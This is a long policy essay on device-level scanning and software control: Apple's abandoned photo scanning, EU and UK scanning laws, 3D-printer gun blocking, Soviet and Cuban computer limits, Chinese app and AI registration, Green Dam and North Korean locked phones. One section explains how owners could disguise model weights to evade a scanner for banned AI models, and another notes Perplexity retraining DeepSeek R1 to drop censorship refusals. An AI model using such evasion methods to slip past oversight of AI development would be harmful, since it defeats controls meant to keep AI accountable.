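In *Bugs in our Pockets*, 14 security researchers (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) objected to the wider system, arguing that client-side scanning would let governments search private files without a warrant or any suspicion. One of them, Ross Anderson, had also criticized trusted computing. Apple limited its scan to photos being uploaded to iCloud, but could remove that limit with an update. Two governments could also collude to add political images to the list of images to scan for. Outsiders could not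 easily check what the list contained, because abuse images are illegal to possess.

They also found the method easy to evade. In one study they cite, researchers made nearly invisible changes to images, and 99.9 per cent of the images then escaped detection. Programmers took barely two weeks to extract a version of Apple's hash function from existing iPhone software. Within 48 hours of the function's publication, others had made harmless pictures with the same hashes as chosen targets.

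Matching can still catch careless people, even though others can evade it. Abelson and colleagues note that Facebook, which scanned on its own servers, reported over 20 million suspected cases in the United States in one year. They add that nobody had published how many of those cases led to prosecutions.

Apple dropped its plan to scan photos for child sexual abuse material in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). The child safety group Heat Initiative asked it to reconsider, arguing that detection protects the privacy of the children in the images. Apple (2023) replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to searches for political or religious material. It added that other companies' systems had wrongly flagged parents for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

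### Scanning law in the EU and the UK

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have let authorities order companies to look for child abuse material even in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Opponents call it Chat Control. The member states' November 2025 version dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report that Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Critics in that report feared that the new version would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

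Temporary EU rules have allowed voluntary scanning for most of the period since 2021. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online* (2026) reports that the EU extended them in 2024 and they lapsed on 3 April 2026. In July, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject their return, but rejection needed 360 votes, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026). The rules therefore came back and will last until April 2028.

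Parliament did secure one important change, which excludes end-to-end encrypted messages from the new rules even before the sender's device encrypts them. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that this prevents client-side scanning of such messages, which the old rules had permitted.

By the start of December 2026, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about other messages. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported that Parliament insisted that companies scan only specific targets with a judge's approval, and that the Commission and member states opposed this. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

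The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages, and does not exempt encrypted ones. The government told Parliament in 2023 that Ofcom would use this power only where technically feasible. Ofcom had not used it by the end of 2025.

In September 2026, the UK government also announced that it was preparing a law to make phones and other devices stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026). The device would need a classifier, a program that judges what a picture shows, because a list of known images would not include a new photo taken by a child. The classifier could block the picture without reporting anyone, so the proposal would not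 necessarily give the police access to people's phones.

### Banknotes and 3D-printed guns

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, and image programs such as Adobe Photoshop will not open detailed scans of them. Manufacturers added these features voluntarily, in cooperation with central banks. Copiers can detect a pattern of small rings printed on many banknotes for this purpose. The system works well because the issuing authorities design the notes that machines must recognize, and there are relatively few designs. AI models carry no common mark, and someone training a model in secret would have no reason to add one.

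Guns are harder to recognize because a gun part can look like an ordinary machine part. Several US states have still passed laws on 3D-printed guns, and two of them apply to the printers themselves. Doctorow had named 3D printers as a likely target for controls in 2011. The table shows what each law requires.

| State | Requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | New printers must check each design and refuse to print guns or parts that turn guns into machine guns | Signed on 26 September, but the printer rule depends on a technical standard that does not yet exist |
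| New York | New printers must include technology to prevent the printing of illegal guns and gun parts | Signed on 27 May; a task force will recommend the standards |
| Colorado | People must not knowingly print working guns or gun parts; printers need no blocking software | Enacted |

California's rule may never take effect. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that the standards body ASTM International must first publish a standard, and the state must then decide that the standard shows blocking is feasible. The state then has two years to write detailed requirements, and the ban on selling printers that don't meet them begins a year later. The state must look for a standard only until July 2029, so if ASTM published one just before then, the ban might not begin until mid-2032. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen,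 2026) reports that printers people already own would stay exempt.

An earlier, stricter version of California's bill would have made it a crime to disable the blocking software to make guns, as Thubron reported in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the bill could tie owners to manufacturer-approved software and threaten the open-source programs that run many printers. New York's law also criminalizes the unlawful possession of gun blueprints, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, so it restricts files as well as machines.

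### Searching for AI models

A scanner could easily find an exact copy of a known model by calculating an ordinary hash of each large file and comparing it with the hashes of forbidden models. There would be practically no risk of an accidental match. The authority could also publish the names of the forbidden models, which is impractical with abuse images.

But changing a single weight changes the hash. Further training alters many weights, and compression rewrites nearly all of them. Encryption makes the file look like random data. A scanner in the operating system could still look for the weights in memory when the owner decrypts the file to run it, but it would have to monitor every program on the computer.

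The authority could try to create an equivalent of a perceptual hash that would recognize a model even after small changes. The owner could respond by changing the model's weights without changing what it does. Suppose one connection in a network multiplies a value by 2, the network replaces any negative result with zero, and the next connection multiplies by 3. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 gives the same output. An owner could make changes like this throughout the network, or reorder parts of it. A better scanner might correct for these tricks, or ask the model test questions and compare its answers with those of known models, but further training could alter the answers too.

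A list of forbidden models cannot include one someone has just trained at home. A scanner could catch the training itself only by judging what programs were doing, which no method can do perfectly. The detectors researchers have tested make mistakes, and disguised programs evade some of them. Even a correct detection would not prove an offence under the draft treaty, which leaves small training runs unrestricted, so the scanner would also have to estimate how much computation the owner had done, possibly over months and on several machines.

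Apple's threshold would not help much in a search for AI models. Apple could ignore a few mistaken matches because it was looking for collections of images, but a person needs only one model. The owner of an ordinary PC could also delete the scanner or install another operating system, so compulsory scanning would require the locked devices and attestation that an authority might have hoped to avoid.

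Scanning would still catch people who did not bother to disguise a file, which might satisfy a ruler but not a safety coalition.

### A million false alarms

Suppose an authority scans one billion devices, of which 1,000 belong to people secretly training AI. The scanner catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others:

false alarms = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The authority now has about 1,001,000 suspects, and only one in a thousand has done anything wrong. Spending an hour on each would take about 500 inspectors a full year.

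| Innocent devices flagged | False alarms per billion devices | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent, the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests on undisguised work | 30 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a trillion, Apple's target for accounts | Almost none | Nearly all |

A second check could remove many of the false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people, and its errors were independent of the first check's, only about 1,000 innocent owners would be flagged by both. In practice, the errors would probably overlap. For example, a student who legally trains small models might set off both checks.

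The authority could also scan fewer people. If all 1,000 offenders were among 10 million owners of powerful graphics cards, scanning only those owners would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 11 would be correct. This would stop working if ordinary laptops became powerful enough for AI development.

The example assumes that every offender gets caught. If half of them escaped detection by disguising their material, the authority would still have a million innocent suspects but only 500 guilty ones. An authoritarian ruler might not mind, since the fear of a search could discourage people from using AI at all. Governments that answer to voters and courts would find a million mistaken accusations much harder to defend.

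### Whether scanning spreads to new targets

Abelson and colleagues predict "enormous pressure" to expand any scanning system. Their main historical example is Green Dam, a program that China ordered manufacturers to include with new PCs in 2009. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. China postponed the order for home users just before it was due to take effect. The case shows that a government can hide a scanner's real purpose, but it is not an example of expansion, because Green Dam had its wider targets from the start.

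The UK has openly expanded scanning on companies' own services. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommended using hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent, whereas earlier rules had focused on child abuse. In November 2026, Ofcom announced that certain services would also have to look for previously unknown child abuse images, starting in early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. This expansion is evidence that scanning rules grow, but because all of the targeted material causes serious harm and none of it is political, it is not evidence that governments will use the rules against their critics.

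Scanning does not always expand in scope. Banknote detection has been limited to banknotes for more than 20 years, and in 2026 the EU narrowed its temporary rules to exclude encrypted messages. The fear that democracies will scan people's phones for political material remains a prediction.

An AI scanner would be easy to turn to such uses. If it compared every large file with a list of hashes, the authority could make it search for a banned film by sending an update that added the film's hash. Publishing the name of each forbidden model would help outsiders notice such additions, because anyone with the original model files could calculate their hashes and look for entries on the list that matched no known model. This check would not work if the list could also contain secret entries, for example for leaked models that the authority did not want to identify.

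## Soviet-bloc limits on personal computers and the lag in computing

A government that restricts computers may damage its own economy. The Soviet Union may be an example, although its computing had fallen behind before personal computers (PCs) existed, and historians have proposed several other causes for the lag. Soviet leaders distrusted any machine that could copy text, and by 1989 Americans had more than 150 times as many PCs per person as Soviet citizens, according to figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Are Freedom's Network*. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, argued in the 1980s that the state's control of information was holding back Soviet computing.

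### Copiers, typewriters and printers

Soviet law prohibited private ownership of printing presses and copying machines, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Import Computer Technology* (1985) reported. Institutes and enterprises could have copiers but kept them in locked rooms, and staff needed permission to use them. The authorities wanted to prevent samizdat, the underground publishing of banned writing, which people mostly produced on typewriters with carbon paper.

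Romania controlled typewriters too. Under a decree that took effect on 28 April 1983, owners had to register them with the police, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. The Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) recalls that owners had to register every year and explain why they needed the machine. The police also kept a sample of each machine's type, which could help them trace anonymous leaflets. Samizdat was less common in Romania than in other communist countries, but Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* attributes this mainly to the secret police, so it is unclear how much the decree contributed.

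A PC with a printer threatened to undo these controls. In *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote that PCs "could revolutionize the samizdat process", partly because people could pass texts around on floppy disks. Some Soviet officials preferred mainframes, large shared computers whose operators could supervise every user. Soviet buyers looking abroad for school computers wanted groups of 16 to 20 machines that shared one printer and had a station from which the teacher could monitor the students. According to the Los Angeles Times, scientific institutes connected their small computers to a mainframe so that nobody could work in secret.

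The authorities controlled who used a computer and what it printed, so they didn't need to know what a program did. That approach would be less useful against AI, because people can use a model on the screen and copy it without printing anything.

### Whether citizens could own a computer

Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*, from about 1985, reported that the Soviet government had not allowed ordinary citizens to own PCs. Other evidence suggests that it discouraged private ownership without consistently forbidding it. The Soviet magazine *Radio* published plans for computers that readers could build at home. The Centre for Computing History's *Radio-86RK (Russia)* reports that the Radio-86RK, which appeared in June 1986, needed 29 chips, down from 200 in the magazine's earlier design. Many factories then began making home computers.

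Price and scarcity kept most people from buying a personal computer. The Agat, the main Soviet school computer, cost at least $3,600 when a typical worker earned $2,500 a year, according to Time. A contributor to the electronics forum Elektroda recalls that only state organizations could buy the Agat, while the simpler BK-0010 was on general sale for 700 roubles without a monitor. That was three or four months' average pay.

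The authorities became more relaxed later in the decade. By 1988, customs officers were letting travellers bring computers into the country, according to a press article reproduced by Tech Insider. The dissident Lev Timofeyev was using a Toshiba computer and a printer to produce 100 copies of his journal *Referendum* every two weeks.

Rules and customs varied across the region:

- **Czechoslovakia:** Two engineers published complete plans for their JPR-1 computer in a hobby magazine, although shops did not even sell parts such as LEDs, according to Hackaday's *Home Computers Behind the Iron Curtain* (2014).
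- **Hungary:** State television taught programming, and cultural centres let people swap copied software. A 1987 trade exhibition used the slogan "computers for everyone", as Képes, in *Computing is for everyone*, describes.
- **Poland:** People brought home computers back from the West, bought them with foreign currency in state-run shops, or traded them at weekend markets. The trade union Solidarity used PCs to publish underground newspapers.
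- **Romania:** The state made copies of a British home computer, the ZX Spectrum, even while it registered typewriters.
- **Yugoslavia:** The country was outside the Soviet bloc but restricted imports of expensive goods, including many computers. Thousands of people built the Galaksija, a home computer whose plans appeared in a magazine around the end of 1983.

Scarcity was therefore a more common obstacle than an outright ban. These hobbyists also show that a government can let people build computers at home and still restrict printing.

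### How far the Soviet Union was behind

The table compares numbers of computers. Its 1970 figures come from the history blog The Digital Antiquarian, its production figures from the CIA, and its 1989 figures from The Christian Science Monitor.

| Date | Measure | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | All computers in use | 5,500 | 62,500 |
| 1984–85 | PC production or sales | A few thousand Agats due in 1985 | 1.5 million PCs sold by IBM alone in 1984 |
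| 1989 | PCs per 1,000 people | Fewer than 1 | More than 150 |

Soviet figures for PC production were inconsistent. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote that the country made only "dozens" a year. His colleague Andrei Yershov said that schools alone would receive more than 1,300 Agat PCs in 1985. Both numbers were tiny compared with the 38.4 million computers of all kinds that the United States had by the end of 1987, according to *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989).

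The CIA reported in *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) that the Soviet government planned to produce 1.1 million PCs by 1990. But in 1989 the country had fewer than one PC per thousand people, or fewer than about 290,000 in total.

The Soviet lag in technology was less extreme than the gap in output. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (March 1985) estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind American ones, and high-performance disk storage about ten years behind. These estimates compared when each country first delivered similar products, and did not account for quality or quantity. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

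Soviet engineers could often reproduce an American chip within a few years, but factories struggled to make large numbers of reliable computers. The Agat, modelled on the Apple II, ran 15 to 30 per cent slower than the original and often broke down. Any explanation of the lag has to account for this difference between designing a computer and mass-producing it.

### The lag before personal computers

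Soviet engineers had their first modern digital computer running in 1951, two years after the British and one year after the Americans. By the mid-1960s, however, the American lead was overwhelming, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979).

Goodman explains that Soviet planners continued to treat computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, while American companies found a huge market in business record-keeping. IBM built more than 14,000 computers in one series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet industry made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 computers over about 15 years. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have obtained better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

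The Soviet bloc's lag in computing began before anyone sold PCs, so limits on private PCs cannot explain it. But Goodman blames other political controls. Travel restrictions kept Soviet engineers from learning directly from Western colleagues, and secrecy slowed the spread of foreign technology within the country.

Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* calls the common belief that Stalin suppressed computing "something of a myth". The Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things control themselves, while the military secretly developed computers.

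In the late 1960s, Soviet leaders decided to base the bloc's main computers on IBM's System/360, a family of machines announced in 1964. This gave their engineers a proven design and plenty of existing software, but they could copy a machine only after IBM had built it. CIA analysts estimated that the bloc's general-purpose computers were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and expected the lag to grow.

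The decision probably prolonged a lag that already existed. The Soviet Union already had a respected design of its own, the BESM-6, but built only about 350 of the machines over 20 years, according to The Digital Antiquarian. Better designs would have helped little without factories that could produce them in quantity.

### Central planning and rival ministries

Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, so they had little reason to risk making or using something new. Outside experts, including Goodman, at a conference summarized in the CIA's 1987 report considered the main obstacle to be an economic system that did not reward people for developing and applying new technology.

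The March 1985 CIA report describes a memory factory in Yerevan where these problems persisted despite foreign equipment. A Japanese company handed over the complete plant in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The cause was reportedly poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese machinery. The product was also nearly obsolete, since the Japanese company stopped making it the same year it handed over the plant.

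Rivalry between ministries also held back Soviet computing. In the 1960s, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for managing the economy. The historians Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters describe how the Finance Ministry and the statistical agency competed over it while other ministries built their own incompatible systems. In 1970, the leadership approved only a reduced version, and the full network was never built.

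The Soviet state could not build Glushkov's computer network, even though it would have given central planners more information about the economy. This is important evidence that fear of free information was not the main cause of the lag in computing.

### The Western embargo

The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to restrict sales of advanced technology to communist countries, including powerful computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Soviet agents set up fake companies to buy some of these machines in Western Europe and smuggle them to Moscow. Smuggled computers could help engineers copy a design, but they could not easily replace a modern chip factory and people who knew how to run it.

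The embargo is a much weaker explanation for the shortage of simple home computers. From January 1985, Western companies could sell basic eight-bit machines to the Soviet Union without a licence. Later that year, a Japanese company won a contract to supply 4,000. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to import only 4,000 to 5,000 PCs for the coming school year. Foreign currency was scarce, imported machines would be hard to repair, and officials wanted to protect domestic production.

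Even before 1985, the Soviet Union did not take full advantage of the technology it could get. Goodman notes that engineers in the bloc could have had more contact with Western specialists and did not use imported computers particularly well. So although the embargo was a serious obstacle to making advanced chips, it was a secondary cause of the overall lag.

### How much the restrictions mattered

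Schools provide the best test, because the Soviet government wanted computers there. In 1985, it introduced a compulsory computing course beginning in the ninth grade. Yershov estimated that the first stage would require a million PCs in more than 50,000 classrooms. The CIA calculated that about 265 schools, fewer than 1 per cent of secondary schools, would have their own computers that year. The rest would teach a version of the course that did not need a computer.

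These machines would have been in supervised classrooms, so they posed less of a political risk than PCs at home, but the state still could not supply them. Allowing more private buyers would have increased competition for scarce computers without immediately producing any more. Stapleton (1989), in *Personal computing in the CEMA community*, found that almost all the problems in promoting PCs in the Soviet Union and its trading partners came from economic and technological weaknesses. There were too few PCs for many questions about their social effects to matter yet.

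Restrictions may have reduced production indirectly by keeping the consumer market small. Western companies sold most of their chips to civilian customers, with defence accounting for only about 7 per cent of the value. Large production runs helped them find and correct manufacturing faults. Soviet factories lacked both the large civilian market and the large production runs. But Soviet planners neglected consumer goods in general, so relaxing the rules on PCs would probably not have created a similar market by itself.

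Graham's argument is more convincing for software. *Time* noted that American hobbyists had developed many refinements in programming by exchanging tips over computer networks. Soviet hobbyists had few computers, and poor telephone lines made it hard to exchange data. But Graham overstated the contrast when he called hackers non-existent in the Soviet Union. A hobby movement had begun there in the early 1980s (Stachniak 2015, *Red Clones*). Supervised institutes could also produce original work, such as *Tetris*, which Alexey Pajitnov wrote in 1984 on a computer at the Academy of Sciences in Moscow.

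Hungary allowed home computing much more freely than the Soviet Union did. Hungarian companies exported games and professional software, including the architectural program ArchiCAD, but the country did not become a leading maker of chips or computers. Easier access to computers seems to have helped people develop skills without solving the problems of manufacturing. Hungary also gave companies more freedom, so access to computers may not fully explain its software exports.

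Central planning, including the rivalry between ministries, explains more of the lag than anything else. The embargo and the copying of IBM machines also helped keep Soviet hardware behind. Secrecy and limits on travel contributed from the beginning, but restrictions on private PCs came too late to cause the original lag and probably harmed software most. The CIA also gave a mixed explanation in March 1985, listing nine unranked causes that included officials' fear of subversive computer use.

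### Cuba's ban on computer sales

Cuba is a clearer case of prohibition. In 2001, a trade ministry resolution barred shops from selling computers, printers and copiers to individuals without special permission. While this restriction was in place, the government expanded supervised access to computing by opening a university in 2002 to train programmers.

The ban ended in 2008, soon after Raúl Castro became president. One of the first desktop computers on sale in Havana cost about $780, more than three years' pay at the average state wage of around $20 a month. Many Cubans still could not afford a computer, though some already owned one built from smuggled or stolen parts.

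Even this case does not show the full harm of prohibition, because Cuba was also poor, centrally planned and under a US embargo. It does show that a government can forbid sales to the public while still training specialists, and that people can get around such a ban. Havana residents later linked thousands of home computers in an unofficial network, which they used for games and file sharing until the government took it over in 2019.

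### What a regime loses by restricting computers

Soviet leaders came to believe that they were losing too much by avoiding computers. They approved the school programme in 1985 even though some officials feared the political consequences. The experts whose views the CIA summarized in 1987 thought the state could contain the political threats, but only by giving up some of the technology's benefits.

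No one can reliably estimate how much the Soviet Union lost by restricting personal computers, because its economy would have produced few of them even without political restrictions. A modern state would probably lose much more by locking down its computers, because people already use them for work, while the Soviet government was mostly withholding machines that people had never owned. A ban limited to unauthorized AI would do less damage if it left other software alone, but a whitelist strict enough to enforce the ban could also stop people from writing ordinary programs.

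Restricting computers might do less harm to a regime that already led in AI than it did to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government needed many more programmers and engineers to catch up with a rival. A leading regime could offer citizens its own AI as a supervised service and use it for some of the programming and research that hobbyists and small companies would otherwise do. If its ban applied worldwide, it would also have less reason to fear that a freer country would overtake it.

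A regime that restricts general-purpose computing would still need to notice useful ideas and put them into production. Soviet engineers were only a year or two behind in computing in 1951, but within 15 years the Soviet Union had fallen far behind because it failed to pursue the uses of computers that American companies were discovering.

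## Software control in China and locked devices in North Korea

The Soviet Union kept computers scarce, whereas China and North Korea have encouraged people to use digital devices while trying to control what the devices do. China mostly leaves computers able to run any program but controls the app stores, networks and public services through which people get software. North Korea alters the devices themselves so that its phones and tablets reject files the state has not approved.

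### App stores and registered apps in China

App stores in China have had to register with the internet regulator since January 2017, according to WilmerHale's *China Requires Registration of App Stores* (2017). The regulator wanted to know whom to hold responsible for illegal apps. In July 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology required developers to register their apps as well. Chinascope's *China Restricts What Apps Can be Installed on Mobile Devices* translates part of the ministry's notice, which forbids network providers, app platforms and device makers from connecting, distributing or preinstalling unregistered apps.

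The law firm Linklaters explains that this extends a system originally meant for websites to every app that connects to the internet. Officials began checking registrations in April 2024. A few companies do much of the enforcement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores* reported that the first 26 app stores to file their details included those of Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. Ben Jiang found that some independent developers expected the rule to stifle innovation and make it harder to use advances from abroad.

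The rule does little to stop programs that work offline, because the owner of a PC or an Android phone can copy them from a memory stick. Apple has more control because iPhones in China don't allow apps from outside its App Store, although someone with a foreign Apple account can still download an app removed from the Chinese store. Apple told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from that store in 2017. In April 2024, it removed the messaging apps WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram on the regulator's orders.

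Apple removed 1,462 apps worldwide at governments' demand in 2023, 1,285 of them at China's, according to its *2023 App Store Transparency Report*. China's total was 1,307 in 2024. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists only 196 for China and 1,213 for Russia, the highest total that year. The drop is weak evidence that China has relaxed its controls. Of the Chinese removals in 2024, 1,131 were games without the required licence and 176 were other apps, according to Heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. The figures also exclude apps that developers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

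### The network filter and the people who get around it

Chinese companies can lease approved international connections for their own use, but since 2017 anyone offering a VPN service across the border has needed the government's permission. Courts have punished sellers most severely, sentencing one man in 2017 to five and a half years in prison for running a VPN business. Police can fine users up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,000), but have fined them only occasionally.

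The national filter, often called the Great Firewall, blocks forbidden addresses and looks for VPN traffic. Encrypted traffic can be hard to identify, so the filter sometimes relies on rough rules. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu et al., 2023) found that it let through connections with signs of ordinary use, such as readable text, and blocked some of the rest. The paper calculated that applying these rules everywhere would block about 0.6 per cent of normal traffic. The filter applied them only to certain foreign data centres, and even there blocked only about a quarter of the suspicious connections. Its operators seem to have accepted more evasion to get fewer false alarms, a choice that an authority scanning computers for AI would also face.

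The political scientist Margaret Roberts found that about 5 per cent of urban residents used a VPN in 2015, while commercial surveys of internet users have given figures of up to about 30 per cent. Roberts argues that censorship works largely by making information inconvenient to reach, so most people don't bother.

An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang supports her. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them. But after a few months of encouragement, many students kept reading foreign news. A sudden block can also create demand for VPNs. Millions of people acquired them when China blocked Instagram in 2014, according to a study by Roberts and William Hobbs.

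Inconvenience would be much less effective against unauthorized AI development. Someone prepared to spend months training a model has a strong reason to get around a filter, and needs to bypass it only long enough to download the software, data and weights.

### Registered AI services and freely available models

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check separately that it refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect, NDTV reported. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 services.

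The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. They also do not stop people from privately running the open-weight models that Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent publish. China blocks the American model library Hugging Face, but Alibaba runs a domestic alternative, ModelScope, where anyone can download models.

Registration cannot control a model's answers once its weights are public. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid, then published the new weights. China has tolerated this loss of control, and its AI companies have gained users around the world. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised fines and added the law's first mention of AI, but did not require personal computers to block unapproved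 programs.

China shows that a state can regulate AI services used by hundreds of millions of people without locking their computers. It has not tried to ban independent AI development, so it is not an example of a successful ban.

### Green Dam

China once tried to put a software control, the Green Dam filter mentioned earlier, on every new PC. In May 2009, the industry ministry told manufacturers to supply it with every computer sold in the country from 1 July. *China's Green Dam*, a study by the OpenNet Initiative, whose researchers test internet censorship, found no precedent anywhere for a national order to include one company's software on personal computers.

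Green Dam was intrusive and worked badly. If someone typed the web address of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, the program could close the whole browser. It could also close Notepad, a simple text editor, if the address appeared there. It reacted to addresses that the browser suggested too, so typing one letter sometimes closed the browser. The only picture the researchers saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article. An update then removed most of the pornography filters and left the political ones in place, probably by mistake.

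In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) report that they needed less than 12 hours to find flaws that would let any website take control of a visitor's PC. Green Dam's makers repaired one of the flaws, and the researchers found another in just over an hour. Wolchok and colleagues describe reporting users to the authorities as an option in the program, but the OpenNet Initiative saw no sign that its log of visited sites left the computer.

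Chinese internet users organized petitions, and a Beijing lawyer demanded a public hearing. American officials called the order a barrier to trade, while computer companies warned about security. The ministry postponed the order hours before the deadline. *China backs down from requirement for Web filter* (McDonald, 2009) called this a rare reversal. In August, the minister admitted the plan had not been thoughtful enough, according to International Business Times' *Q+A*, and said the government would not force the program on all consumers.

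Schools and internet cafes still had to install Green Dam, but OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009) reported that by October some had uninstalled it or never had it. The ministry had told manufacturers to report how many PCs they shipped with the program, but its order set no penalties and did not stop owners from removing it.

Green Dam's failure shows that even an authoritarian government may retreat when a control on PCs damages trade and angers users at home. It is weaker evidence about what China could do with a better program, because the ministry gave manufacturers only six weeks to install defective software. The government could also drop the requirement because its network filter still worked. A government trying to stop people from running AI offline could not fall back on a network filter.

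### Red Star and the Woolim tablet

*Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* (Grunow and Schiess, 2017) analyzes two North Korean systems. The first was a leaked copy of Red Star 3.0, a desktop operating system that North Korean programmers made by modifying Linux. The researchers could not observe how people in the country used it, and their copy lacked at least one file.

Red Star protects itself against changes. Grunow explained in a 2015 talk with Schiess that the computer restarts at once if someone alters certain files. It checks them again during start-up, so it can restart endlessly. A program that looks like a virus scanner also deletes any file that matches a hidden list. The researchers suspected that the list contained phrases from forbidden documents but could not confirm it.

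The system also marks documents, pictures and videos. It encrypts the serial number of the computer's hard disk and writes the result into the file, sometimes as soon as the user plugs in a memory stick. If someone copies a picture to a second Red Star computer, that computer adds its own mark. Officials who found the picture could then trace its path from one computer to the next. The marking did not always work, and a skilled user could remove the marks.

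But Red Star does not restrict which programs people run. Users can install software, and the system includes a tool that gives them full administrative control. Someone with a powerful enough PC could use Red Star for AI if they could obtain the programs and data. North Korea's best-known computer system thus monitors its users but leaves the PC a general-purpose machine, and the state relies on other measures to keep such machines from most people.

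The second system, the Woolim tablet, came much closer to a lockdown. It was a Chinese tablet with a modified version of Android and no built-in Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It accepted two kinds of digital signature, which the state now uses on smartphones as well. Williams and Schiess, in *Project Reveal*, a 2022 study of newer devices, explain what happens when someone copies a file to a phone:

1. The phone checks that the file is one of the accepted types, which include common text, picture, audio and video formats and Android apps.
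2. It looks for a government signature. Only the state has the secret key that creates one, but every phone holds a public key that can verify it.
3. If there is none, the phone looks for its own signature, which it adds to photographs and documents created on it. This signature contains the phone's identity in encrypted form.
4. If it finds neither, it deletes the file.

A photograph taken on one device therefore won't open on another unless the state approves it. The same check would stop an unapproved AI app. It should also reject a file of model weights, which is not an accepted file type and would have no valid signature.

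North Korea's software whitelist may still let people train AI models in spreadsheets, because the Pyongyang 2425, a phone released in 2019, came with an office suite. But a phone's limited speed and memory would keep any such model tiny, so the state has little reason to care.

### Smartphones and how people evade the controls

North Korea's first smartphones had no signature system. The state added one around 2012, after people began using their phones for foreign videos, and spent about two years getting owners to upgrade. At first, each app checked files separately, and some files still opened in the web browser. Later phones checked files in the operating system, which closed that gap.

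North Korean phones also take screenshots at intervals and store them where the owner cannot delete them. A phone that the BBC obtained in late 2024 did so every five minutes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *North Korea's Secret Surveillance Through Smartphones Exposed*. Officials inspect phones at random, so the screenshots discourage people from opening forbidden material.

Two escapees from North Korea told Williams and Schiess that they had disabled the controls with software from abroad. One estimated that less than 10 per cent of people had tried this, and the other that about 30 per cent of the university students he knew had done it. Both figures are guesses, and the students were an unusually skilled group. Some owners disabled the controls only to get a game or a photo filter, or to resell the device for more.

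The state responded by blocking file transfers by cable on later phones. A 2020 law also made installing "a mobile phone manipulation program" a crime punishable by forced labour. Much of the knowledge needed for this evasion came from programmers whom the government had trained and sent to work in China. 38 North's *Project Reveal* (2022) concludes that such evasion is possible only because the state encourages students to study subjects such as computer science.

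### Whether a large economy could do the same

North Korea began with few devices to control. Most people still don't own a PC, so the state could leave Red Star fairly open and concentrate on phones. One of the escapees needed stamps from the police and the security agency to buy a phone, and waited about three months. He said shops diverted most of their phones to market traders, so even this system could be bypassed.

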